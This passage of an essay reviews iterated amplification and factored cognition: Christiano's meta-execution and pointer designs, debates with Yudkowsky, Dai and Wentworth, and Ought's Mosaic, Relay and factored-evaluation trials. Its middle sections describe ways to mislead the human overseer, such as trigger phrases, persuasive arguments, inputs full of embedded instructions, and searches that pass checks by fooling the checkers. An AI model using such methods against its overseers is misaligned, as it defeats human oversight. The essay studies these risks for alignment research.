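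Closed pointers help because they let the same sub-question come from more parents. "When did [a] happen?" can arise for any event, whereas "When did the Wall Street Crash happen?" arises only for one. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right measure of complexity and expected somebody to find a better definition. Even with a good definition, each piece has to be simpler than the last, and the splitting has to continue until every piece is simple enough to be safe.

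### How little H would see

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders points out that readers of Christiano's work could picture H, whom Saunders calls the overseer, in two very different ways. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer can receive only inputs from a limited set, and passes on everything else without looking at it.

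Christiano had guessed that 10⁸ random questions would probably contain no attack and that 10³⁰ might well contain one. Saunders worked out how much a person could see if the set of possible inputs had a size in that range:

| Type of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
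| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

He estimated that ordinary English, which is more predictable, would allow 10 to 38 words. That is enough for "Is #1 empty?" but not for a paragraph of a novel.

With so few possible inputs, a prewritten table listing H's action for each one could replace her. At Christiano's rate of about 200,000 questions a year for one person, filling in a table of 10⁸ inputs would take roughly 500 years of work, which is a lot but possible. The table also helps test intuitions because, as Saunders argues, anyone who doubts that many calls to a fixed table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

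The table makes it harder to argue that the system is safe because it reasons like a person. People often rely on knowledge they can use only when they see the whole task. A low-bandwidth overseer can't use that knowledge unless somebody turns it into explicit steps. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and then the AI would learn from the result. This made him more nervous about whether Christiano's plan would work.

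Christiano hopes the group can make up for lost abilities, such as translating whole sentences, by learning to use dictionaries, human experts and other outside sources, though it would have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks. A commenter objected that the system could then be secure or perform as well as its competitors, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular methods of training AI, and that copying human expertise raised separate problems.

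He was more hopeful about recognising images. He had played three informal rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in a picture. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and defend the claim about the ears with another about the angle between two lines. If the debaters still disagree when they reach a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same claims in reverse to classify the image. Three rounds are weak evidence, but they show how a judgment that people make at a glance might be split into small steps.

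### Three ways to mislead H

Whether smaller pieces protect H depends on the attack. Christiano first considers a person who malfunctions whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, nobody has to read the whole phrase. One helper could interpret the sentence as "[x] does not have property [z]", and another could find out that [z] means "is doing [w]". Only the people further down learn that [w] is "playing solitaire".

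The phrase could also come up by accident in what the helpers write to each other, and an attacker might try to make this happen. Christiano suggests that H vary her wording at random, so that an outsider can't make any particular unusual phrase likely. This conflicts with caching, which repeats the same wording every time a context recurs. An attacker who knew the stored actions could look for an input that leads to the phrase. If the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", Christiano thinks the starting agent is too easy to attack for the method to help.

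Arguments that convince people although they shouldn't are harder to handle. Splitting such an argument into words doesn't help, because someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. For some arguments, H can judge this without knowing the subject. If [a] means "all [p] are [q]" and [b] means "[r] is a [p]", she can accept "[r] is a [q]" whatever the letters stand for. But she can't judge by form alone whether three witness statements make it likely that a man was at home.

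Christiano believed that people could find procedures for evaluating arguments that were at least slightly more abstract than reading them and consulting their intuition, but he regarded this as a question for experiments. He also worried that an argument might still seem convincing when people examined how they had evaluated it, then examined that examination, and so on, in which case adding levels would not defeat it. But he found it hard to think of a plausible example. He thought a much more likely problem was that people would be unable to evaluate arguments through meta-execution and would have to read them directly.

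His last case is an intuition that people can't explain. Someone may be able to answer a certain kind of question in twenty seconds without knowing how they do it, and an attacker may find a question of that kind that they get badly wrong. Meta-execution can change the surrounding questions, but if no one can break the intuition itself into smaller steps, somebody still has to see the misleading question.

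### Whether harm can survive being split up

The tree may still do something harmful even if nobody reads dangerous text. In Christiano's example, one H asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another H asks which behavior is best according to that description. Both questions seem reasonable, but if the description is slightly wrong, the second H will look for whatever behavior scores highest on it, and that could be something the user would hate.

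Zhu gives the example of a group that wants to increase YouTube's revenue. Some members decide to aim for more views. Others take on that goal without knowing its purpose and count every view three times, which raises the number but not the revenue. This kind of mistake is harder to avoid when each person sees less information.

Christiano acknowledged that being sensible is not enough to prevent such failures. H would also need to know which kinds of search or optimisation are dangerous, and avoid starting them. Christiano thought a sufficiently cautious person might conceivably manage this already, but he mainly hoped that researchers would understand the problem better.

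An attacker could also exploit the tree's ability to run any program. A commenter imagined an input made up of instructions, which the tree carries out one harmless step at a time. A similar attack on ordinary computers, *return-oriented programming*, links together short pieces of code already on the machine, so the attacker doesn't have to add harmful code.

Small views may make this attack harder to notice. Someone who read the whole input might see that a supposed letter from a customer was full of strange instructions, but people who each see one word can discover this only if someone thinks to ask about the letter as a whole. The commenter's discussion therefore ended with a tradeoff: hiding the input makes each H harder to corrupt but may make the whole system less secure.

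Christiano later added a note to his original argument for security amplification. He still found the basic approach plausible, but said it was now clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Trials with a larger view are still informative about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders points out that if people can't break tasks down when they have time to read several pages, they won't be able to when they see only a few words. If they succeed with the larger view, they can try to break each resulting task down further.

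## Whether passing a reference can pass on understanding

An H who holds a pointer to a calculus textbook can send any page of it to anyone in the tree. Whether the tree can then do calculus is another matter. The designs rest on an argument with three premises:

| Premise | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Storage | People can write any object that is too large to read as nested messages that point to one another. |
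| Splitting | People can divide every operation they need into steps that each look at a small part of the object. |
| Finding | H can tell from what she has open which part to open next. |

If all three are true, a tree can work with ideas that none of its members grasps.

Christiano wrote in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, that a tree can do science only if people divide up both the knowledge and the work they do with it. His example was a theory of the form "reality is the only thing that satisfies both {A} and {B}", where the braces are pointers. One person takes responsibility for {A} and another for {B}, and somebody else can reason about the theory without opening either pointer.

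Ought was more cautious about splitting, and in its 2018 talk it treated how far people can break up cognitive work as an open question. The finding premise is a reconstruction. Christiano and Ought don't state it, but the argument depends on it, because if nobody knows what to open, the tree has to open everything.

### Sorting a list

The million-item list satisfies all three premises. Nested messages can hold it, and H can merge sorted halves one comparison at a time. H also doesn't have to search for the items to compare, because they are always the ones at the front of each half.

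Whether a list is in order depends only on neighbouring items. If 999,999 people each check a different neighbouring pair in a list of a million items, and every pair is in order, then the whole list is in order, although nobody has seen more than two items. Someone who read the entire list would learn nothing more about whether it is in order.

Splitting the task fails if we change it slightly, so that the items are poems and the Hs rank them by quality. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each judgment could be sensible, but no ranking agrees with all of them, and the merged list will depend on which poems were compared. The poems are as easy to store as before, and every H still knows which two to open, but comparing poems in pairs doesn't settle how good they are.

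### The meaning of a sentence

In a discussion on LessWrong, the researcher Wei Dai asked William Saunders to imagine an H who translates between two languages better than the best machine but sees only a few words at a time. Her skill works on whole sentences, so she can't use it. The only way Dai could see for a tree of such people to match a machine translator was to work through the arithmetic of the machine's neural network, ignoring everything they knew about either language.

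Christiano, who joined the exchange afterwards, thought people could do something less mechanical. Part of the tree would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, and another part would turn that into the other language. He illustrated the representation with the phrase "something you design for the present". Slightly simplified, one candidate meaning looks like this:

| Pointer | What H sees when she opens it |
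|---|---|
| #1 | An expression that refers to #2 and whose use implies #3 |
| #3 | There is a #4 for which #5 and #6 are true |
| #5 | The speaker is addressing #4 |
| #6 | #4 regularly designs #2 for use at the time of designing it |

The meaning takes up far more space than the phrase, but each message is short enough for a low-bandwidth H. If she opens #5, she learns that a speaker is addressing somebody, and she doesn't need to know that the phrase is about design.

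Dai then asked how the tree would handle a whole sentence, and picked a subtly ambiguous one, which begins with "some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to say that they were unable to keep still for long.

In Christiano's procedure, H goes through every way to divide the sentence into two phrases. For each division, she asks helpers for the most plausible meanings of each phrase, then asks how those meanings combine. If she divides the sentence after "class", one helper might reply that the first part is a noun phrase that refers to #1 and implies #2. Another might reply that the rest is a verb phrase whose subject satisfies #3 and whose use implies #4. Somebody can then work out, without opening any pointers, that the sentence implies #2 and #4 and claims that #1 satisfies #3.

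Christiano called the full procedure exponentially slow. The sentence has 20 words, so it can be divided in 19 places, and each resulting phrase can be divided again. If the system never reuses an answer, the helpers face 3¹⁹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion. If it does reuse answers, it has only 210 different phrases to interpret, and there are 1,330 ways to divide one of them in two. With three candidate meanings per phrase, that leaves 11,970 combinations to consider, which is manageable. So for a single sentence, the amount of computation isn't the main obstacle.

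The ambiguity is a bigger problem. The obvious reading is that certain undisciplined children were unusually restless. Christiano took Dai's other reading to be that the undisciplined children generally tended to be restless. He wasn't sure the tree could reach this reading without searching a large database for similar usage or deliberately checking meanings close to the likely one. The tree can store either reading but may not find the second, because an H who has one phrase open sees no sign that another reading exists.

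### When nobody in the tree has the concept

Dai's next objection was that the tree may lack a concept it needs, such as *implicature*, which is what a speaker suggests without literally saying it. If a teacher reports that some of the children passed, listeners usually infer that others failed, although the sentence would also be true if all of them passed. An H who has never heard of implicature may record only the literal meaning. If the whole field of linguistics is wrong about something, every H will make the same mistake.

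Saunders suggested running a question several times with different approaches, but agreed that this wouldn't correct an error that everyone shares. He had more hope for feedback. Suppose a customer sends back a bad translation with the correct one. The tree could be used to find what change to each sub-answer would have made the result better, and then to do the same one level down. Saunders compared this to the way neural networks learn, and estimated that one pass would take about as much work as running the tree once.

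Dai doubted that people could do it. A programmer debugging translation software can use her own sense of the language to judge whether an intermediate result is reasonable, but an H who sees only a few words can't. If one large subtree has judged how likely reading A is and another has judged reading B, H can tell from the correct translation that the comparison went wrong, but not where.

Saunders thought designers could prepare for this by storing the methods people use, as well as the facts, in a record that the tree can look up and revise. This would repair some mistakes. If "some" is recorded as meaning "at least one", a few corrections could add "and often not all". But nobody would learn from those corrections that "she tried to open the door" often suggests that she failed. Somebody would have to notice what the two cases have in common, which amounts to inventing the concept of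 implicature.

Christiano planned to add each failure to a store of experience and rely on the tree to make better decisions from it. He didn't expect to fix errors by tracing them back. He aimed to make fewer errors than a model trained directly on the task.

Dai replied that a tree that met this target would have to invent linguistic concepts its members didn't know, and could then presumably do science in general. In that case, nobody could show that the scheme was hopeless by naming a task it couldn't do, because its defenders could always say that the tree would invent whatever it needed. This is a fair complaint about the form of the argument, because if the splitting premise allows concepts that nobody has yet, no failed attempt at splitting counts against it.

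Christiano answered that a trained translation model doesn't do linguistic research either. It has some other mechanism, and the tree should use the same one. Dai asked how the tree would find that mechanism. Christiano said it would take some trial and error, and gave the example of a sealed box containing 20 randomly connected logic gates. An observer can see its inputs and outputs, but at some point can only guess and check.

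This partly meets the objection. A tree could discover by trial that a rule improves translations, then store and apply it, even though nobody in the tree could explain why it works. But people wanted the tree because they would understand and endorse its steps. Christiano accepted that an opaque rule would need a separate argument that it was safe. He also warned that searching for whole trees that perform well would bring back the usual problems of machine learning.

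### A problem halfway through a textbook

Stuhlmüller's example of a particularly hard case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has usually solved many easier problems and built up concepts and rules of thumb along the way. In a tree where nobody works for more than 15 minutes, people have to replace this gradual learning with explicit steps. "It's not entirely clear to me how to do that," he said.

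He suggested starting by turning the relevant parts of the book into nested representations of meaning, like the one for "something you design for the present". People could then ask whether the statement behind #1 implies the statement behind #2. He compared this to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which tried to write down knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. He thought the tree's main advantage was that its designers could accept exponentially large computations.

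A simple calculus problem illustrates what the student has and the tree may lack. Of all rectangles with a perimeter of 20 cm, which has the largest area? If one side is *x*, the other is 10 − *x*, and the area is

$$A(x) = x(10 - x) = 10x - x^2, \qquad A'(x) = 10 - 2x$$

The derivative is zero when *x* is 5, so the answer is a square.

Pointers let the tree store the information it needs. For example, chapter four can contain the definition of a derivative, with a pointer to the definition of a limit in chapter three, and any H can pass it on.

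Finding that chapter is harder, because the problem mentions rectangles and area but not derivatives. An H who scans the table of contents may well go to the chapter on geometry. She could assign a helper to each chapter, which is practical for one book but less so for a library. The helper given the chapter on slopes would also have only a few minutes to read it and the problem, and to recognise that it applies to a problem about rectangles.

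Fluency, the ability to use a concept quickly and in the right place, is a further stage. Suppose a longer problem takes ten steps, and the book offers 50 rules to try at each one. That gives about 10¹⁷ possible sequences. A practised student who sees only three sensible options at each step has 59,049. She may not be able to explain why the other 47 rules look unpromising, and rereading the definitions won't teach an H to pick out the sensible ones.

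The tree could try every sequence and keep one that works, which fits Stuhlmüller's tolerance for large computations. Christiano likewise suggested that brute-force search could replace insight, but he warned that a powerful search may find an answer that passes the check by fooling the checkers. People can check each step of a proof by fixed rules, but they have no such rules for judging an engineering design or a theory of what a user wants, so for those tasks the hard part moves from finding an answer to evaluating it.

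### Copies that live for a day

Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that each run for one day, start with arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, mathematics that none of them has learned, unless they were simply operating a machine that ran an AI program.

Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of second derivatives has a trillion entries. The method never writes out this table, and only calculates the result of multiplying it by one list of a million numbers at a time. A tree with pointers could similarly use an object without writing it out in full, so the object's size would not prevent a pointer from passing on understanding of it.

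Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he saw no comparison that would let someone who doesn't understand calculus use the method in an engineering design. Even if there were one, such a person would be very unlikely to think of it.

Yudkowsky objects to splitting. The tree can run any program, so in that sense it can carry out the method. But he compares people in that position to an immortal dog that has learned to operate a Turing machine, and asks how they would come up with the program.

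Yudkowsky also objects to how the designers want to use the argument's conclusion. He thinks that even if a tree can work with ideas that none of its members grasps, a person's good intentions normally apply only to things they understand. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky points out that this person has no way to express their own taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant.

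He had called Christiano's design a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" after Christiano described people who live for a day and pass around other agents' phone numbers, while nobody sees the whole picture. The phone numbers work like pointers to agents.

A commenter thought companies were a more hopeful comparison, because they achieve things no employee could alone and their executives have a fairly good idea of what the whole company is doing. But executives may spend years building that overview, while the agent at the top of Yudkowsky's tree has only a day to form one.

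Christiano replied in the same post that he wasn't assuming a system with good parts must be good. In his view, systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimization inside them. He hoped to start with agents that did no harmful optimization, then combine them without introducing any. His reply answers the charge that he judged the whole by its parts, but it doesn't explain how the agents would come to understand second derivatives.

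On that question, he expected even people with little time to eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about whether cognitive work can be split up, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

In the comments, Christiano replied more specifically about calculus, arguing that if people can formalise something, they can easily distribute the formal version among many individuals. He argued that intuition only lets someone reach quickly what they could reach slowly by following the formal rules, and that a trained model can learn that shortcut later.

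This is a good defence of storage, and it makes splitting plausible for anything already in the textbook. An H can check that the derivative of 10*x* − *x*² is 10 − 2*x* without any feel for calculus. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, whose agents have no textbook and would have to formalise calculus themselves before they could distribute it. The reply also doesn't explain how an H would know when calculus is relevant.

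Christiano granted that some abilities can't be split up, and credited Dai with the argument. A person who has practised a task may have a good method stored in her brain that works only on inputs like those she practised on. The translator, for example, needs whole sentences, and a scientist might need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind. The tree can't extract such a method by showing the person smaller pieces, so it has to develop one again from data.

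Christiano thought the important question was whether people who had never learned the task could still eventually do it. This is close to what Yudkowsky had asked, and the reply does not answer it.

### How much each person must learn first

Christiano asked another sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, would fail to match one scientist with a year. The commenter thought they would probably succeed, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each (about 190 years of thinking time in total) could match one with a week unless they acted as "human transistors".

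Whether a newcomer can contribute depends on how much time she has left after catching up. If she needs two days to learn what others have found, she has five days of a week left to add to it, but in ten minutes she can't finish learning it. Another commenter was less confident that a week would be enough, and could imagine a scientist spending all of it catching up before a replacement arrived and did the same.

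Pointers are meant to reduce what each person has to learn by letting her skip most of the subject. This works only if she, or whoever wrote her question, knows which parts she can safely skip. So the benefit depends on the finding premise, and experts usually learn a subject before they judge which parts of it can be skipped.

Christiano asked what one person can do with knowledge that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge spread among its members. One suggestion was a search in which exploring each branch reveals something about the others, as when a chess player finds a good reply to one move and then sees the other moves differently. Christiano answered that an H in one branch could have helpers run the other branch again as a sub-question. This works in principle but takes a great deal of computation, which he accepted because the tree doesn't have to be fast. However, the H still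 has to suspect that the other branch contains something useful.

*A note about differential technological development* also raises a doubt about storage. It argues that work such as Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry seems to need a researcher who withdraws for years to rebuild the basic concepts. Fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, which a later generation replaces.

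A nested structure records a subject in the terms its writers chose. If those terms are slightly wrong, each message may look reasonable to the person who opens it, and the fault may be visible only to someone who has much of the subject in mind at once. The history suggests that the people who made these advances relied on something other than access to the literature. It doesn't prove that a tree would fail, because no one has tested whether a thousand physicists, each working only briefly with a good set of pointers, could produce general relativity.

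Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, in a way that looked fair and without acting as transistors. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For the hardest tasks, people would work out only some parts of the tree in full, and fill in other parts when a sceptic challenged them.

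Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said he thought they had not. He was happy with the progress on some easier physics questions, but it had been much slower than he had hoped, and he invited the reader to check again in a year.

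## Ought's Patchwork, Mosaic and Affable: what was built and what the trials found

Ought ran experiments to test whether people could split up hard questions. In 2018 it built three prototypes of a question-answering tree, called Mosaic, Patchwork and Affable, and a simpler app called Relay that had no tree. By the end of the year, Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of trials, half in Mosaic and half in Relay.

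### Four apps in one year

Ought published its taxonomy of possible designs in March 2018 and picked one of them to build. By July it had released Mosaic and Patchwork. Relay and Affable followed in the second half of the year.

| App | Builder | Purpose | Automation | Group trials in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber | Let people create and edit question trees with pointers in a web browser | None | Yes |
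| Patchwork | Ben Weinstein-Raun | Work out the foundations for a later Mosaic at the command line | Repeats stored actions | No |
| Relay | Ben Goldhaber | See how people divide up work when the software doesn't impose a tree | None | Yes |
| Affable | Derek Elkins | Succeed Patchwork as a base for several experimental designs | Repeats stored actions and exports them as code | No |

So no group of users ever worked with an app that had caching. Ought expected its work on caching and its work with groups of users to merge, with software gradually taking over more of the participants' work. Elkins prepared for this in Affable by keeping everything in a database that other programs could read, which would also make it easier to turn Affable into a web app.

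In July 2018, Ought thought it should perhaps have delayed Mosaic until it had worked out the concepts in a command-line program. Writing Patchwork had taught it more about the design problems, and it now expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic. Ought lists reflection, budgets and failed answers among the unsolved problems in Patchwork's README, along with what should happen if a user asks a top-level question that somebody else is already working on.

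The regret is understandable, since a command-line program is easier to throw away than a web app. But Ought was still working on the foundations in December, so if it had waited for them, it would not have had a web app for the trials it ran that autumn.

### Reading questions in 90 seconds

Until July, Ought had tested Mosaic only informally, with one person filling in every workspace. Using one person made the task too easy, because someone who had read a passage in one workspace still remembered it in the next. Ought wanted to measure how much harder the work became when different people answered different parts of the tree. It planned a trial with about five participants and a manager who would hand out the work.

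The manager's job was harder than expected. If eight people each spend 90 seconds on a workspace, the manager has to make a new assignment about every 11 seconds. Zak Miller, who had taken over development of Mosaic, therefore added an automatic scheduler. It prevented two people from working in the same workspace at once and spread the work evenly across the top-level questions.

Ought then ran seven online trials in two months. Each lasted an hour and had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Together, the participants spent about 50 hours, including strategy discussions. In six of the trials, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. All but the last trial had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

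Participants finished only a few of the questions they tried. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with a tree, about twelve times as long. Since each session lasted an hour, participants had little chance of finishing most questions. Ought thought they could have answered many or all of them with more time, but they didn't get more time in any of the seven trials.

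Some of this overhead comes from the handovers. If a participant spends 30 seconds reading the question and notes, and 30 seconds writing something a stranger can understand, she has only 30 seconds to think. The next participant has to do the same.

Ought also suspected that the time limit made the problem harder than necessary, because it made people frantic as well as forcing them to divide the work. Miller added a limit on the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace, and Ought became more optimistic about trials with a limit of perhaps 400 characters, or about 65 words. A participant could spend ten minutes on those words if she needed to, so the trial would test whether people can manage with a small view without also testing how fast they work. This is closer to Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer, although 65 words is still well above his estimate of 10 to 38.

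In early internal tests, Ought asked participants to limit their own actions, for instance by not opening too many pointers. It dropped these rules because they made it complicated to take part. Participants could then do anything Mosaic allowed, so any limit had to be built into the software.

To save time, Ought introduced *oracles*, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. Suppose a reading question leads to the sub-questions "What does 'grudging' mean?" and "Does the narrator admire her uncle?" Few people doubt that a tree of participants could look up a word, so an oracle answers the first question immediately and the other participants work on the second.

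This makes good use of an hour, but a correct final answer is then weaker evidence that decomposition works. Someone has to judge in advance which sub-questions are easy, and they may be wrong. An oracle who has read the whole passage may also give a better answer than a tree of people with small views would have produced.

The participants also needed shared habits, such as when to hand back unused time. Ought concluded that it needed mostly the same people each week so they could become skilled at breaking questions down. It described the method's difficulty as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the trials had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

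The trials tested whether intelligent beginners could split up a reading question under time pressure. They provided much less evidence about pointers, because an SAT passage is short enough to read in a few minutes, and the need to pass it around unread came mostly from the 90-second limit. They did not test lazy evaluation or caching, since Mosaic had neither. Participants could get at most seven hours of practice from the sessions, including the discussions.

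### Relay: the same difficulty without a tree

Goldhaber ran Relay, based on an idea by Buck Shlegeris, from September to November 2018 to explore alternatives to the question tree. Participants took turns at programming puzzles from the website Project Euler, one of which was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and the next person continued from whatever was there.

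According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems. They solved four.

This is not clear evidence that the relay failed, because the average problem received only seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, and fifteen problems received fewer than five attempts. One participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Participants would probably have left many problems unsolved even if the relay had been as efficient as working alone. Some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone either.

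On one problem, three participants in a row built on each other's work and reached the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer off by only 10⁻⁸. The longest chain had 41 people, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one line of their code still contained a mistake when the last person finished. Finding a mistake in a program of that size was difficult in the ten minutes each person had.

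One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing all ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when the notes named a step he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Such a step is essentially a sub-question, so even without a tree, people did best when somebody had separated out a small piece of the work.

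Some participants also began to label their notes and cross out old ones so that the next person could tell what to skip. A closed pointer with a good label would do this more neatly, but it would not have exposed the mistake in the 41-person chain, because a pointer lets people use code without reading it. A test for each piece of code might have exposed it, and Ought listed writing such tests among the habits that seemed to help.

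Goldhaber later said he didn't think there was much to conclude about whether people can split up hard problems in general. The low success rate could have been due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### John Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the outcome had been predictable. In August 2022 he published what he called a rant against splitting up problems as an approach to alignment, warning readers that it was deliberately uncharitable. It drew 53 comments, more than any other post listed on LessWrong's page about Ought.

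Wentworth called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy". He argued that real bureaucracies work badly because coordination is difficult, even though most people in them are honestly trying to help. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at dividing up cognitive work. A Relay participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

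This fits the ten-page document, but not the problem that three people solved by building on each other's work. Participants solved only four problems, so the story about the person who ignored the notes can apply to at most the other three.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted results like these before anyone played. He had expected one hard puzzle to take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, which would mean at least 1,500 people. For an easier puzzle, he thought the fifth person might ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer.

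Shah was still more hopeful about trees of AI models, because copies of one model would have less reason for office politics. Designers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it, while a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, but he thought that if the whole approach depended on it, proposals should say so and testing such procedures on people should be a high priority for researchers. Ought had hardly begun such tests, since the participants in Mosaic had not yet settled on a consistent set of rules.

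In another reply, Wei Dai pointed out that economic theory attributes most organisational inefficiency to conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had trouble coordinating. He thought prices are useful even among people who agree, because they show how much something is worth to somebody else. An H with unused steps has no such signal to help her decide whether to return them.

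Wentworth also worried that persuasive messages could spread up a large tree whether or not they were true. Suppose one helper ignores her question and instead replies with a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person who reads the message will pass it on if she finds it convincing. In a very large tree there would be many such messages, and the most persuasive would get furthest. Closed pointers could slow their spread but not rule it out, because somebody has to open the final answer.

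One commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, gave an example that bears on the finding premise. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and he had needed to know about lasers, algorithms and the customer's requirements to notice this. His teams of ten worked because their members constantly explained things to each other, and he thought that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed. With pointers, an H reading the laser's specifications could open the description of the algorithm in one step, but she wouldn't learn from the specifications that she should.

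Other commenters pointed out that companies accomplish things no individual could. Wentworth agreed, but said that HCH requires a group to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work. He added that a single piece that people can't split would stop a larger project. This is true if everyone in the tree has the same few minutes. It matters less if a designer can give the difficult piece to someone with more time, as Ought did with its oracles, though the tree then no longer consists only of short tasks.

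### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants produce answers with a tree to having them judge experts' answers, an approach it called *factored evaluation*. One reason was that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. Oracles could replace the easy branches, but someone still had to choose which branches to test. Ought considered giving that choice to an opponent who would win by finding a branch where the method fails. With an opponent, the trial would already resemble a contest between a good answer and a bad one.

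Judging an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. If an AI system can already give good answers, and people can tell whether they are good, there is little reason to reproduce them with thousands of small steps.

In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, but one was trying to deceive her. She could ask them up to six questions. The experts each gave an answer to every question, and a different judge had to choose between the two in the same way. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not invent quotations or lie about where in the review a quotation came from.

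This is another way to find the relevant part of a long text. An expert who knows the whole review has a reason to show the judge the passage that helps his case, and his opponent has a reason to show her what he left out, so she doesn't have to guess which page to open. She then relies on the honest expert to find a short quotation that exposes the deception.

Ought reported that by October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, more than in the entire second half of 2018. The trees still grew too large. One had 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and ran for over two months without reaching a decision. Ought then let the two experts choose a single path through the tree and concede the rest. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their ideas worked only for album reviews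 under these rules.

Ought was building a new app, Mosaic2, to run debates and both kinds of tree experiment. It described Mosaic2 as a way to set up different experiments quickly and did not mention caching or laziness among its features.

In its next trial, Ought (2020) had experts complete small arguments before any judge saw them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

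| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. With three other sets of rules, accuracy for the largest arguments ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but its performance was brittle. The results did not show whether adding sub-claims made a significant difference.

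One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting the claim referred to them as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, for example because one had graduated from college. But this evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and it was hard to find a 200-character quotation that would correct the impression.

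A true claim could fail for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph as a whole suggested that the film was good, but no single sentence did. Judges also often failed to notice when an argument left something out. These failures matter for trees with pointers, because an H can open and understand every passage she receives and still not know that a passage she hasn't seen would change her mind.

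### Whether pointers survived

Ought finished its factored evaluation trials around the end of 2019 and moved on to building products with language models. In 2020 it released Elicit, a tool for forecasters, which it later turned into an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought still described Elicit as an application of its earlier idea because it divided a research task into steps that people could inspect.

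Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, lists two further tools from September 2022. The *Interactive Composition Explorer* is a Python library for writing and debugging programs that combine many calls to a language model. The *Factored Cognition Primer* is a tutorial on writing such programs. It covers recursion, sub-questions and debate, but none of its chapter titles or descriptions mention pointers.

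For long texts, the tutorial uses retrieval. A program loads a research paper, asks the model about each paragraph separately to find the relevant ones, then gives the best paragraphs to the model along with the question. The Python program has a reference to the whole paper, but the model only receives text. The model can't pass the paper to a helper or decide to open another section, whereas H could do both in Patchwork.

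This makes sense when model calls are cheap, because a program can check all 200 paragraphs of a paper at once and nobody has to guess which to open. But it judges each paragraph separately, so it would have trouble with the film review, where the activists' ages became clear only from several remarks taken together, each of which might have seemed irrelevant alone.

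## Language models that receive a reference to their input

In Ought's tutorial, a Python program held a reference to a paper, and the model received only the text the program selected. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave the model itself a reference to its input. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary language model connected to a programming session. A user still sends it a prompt and gets an answer, but the model doesn't have to read the whole prompt.

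### How the loop works

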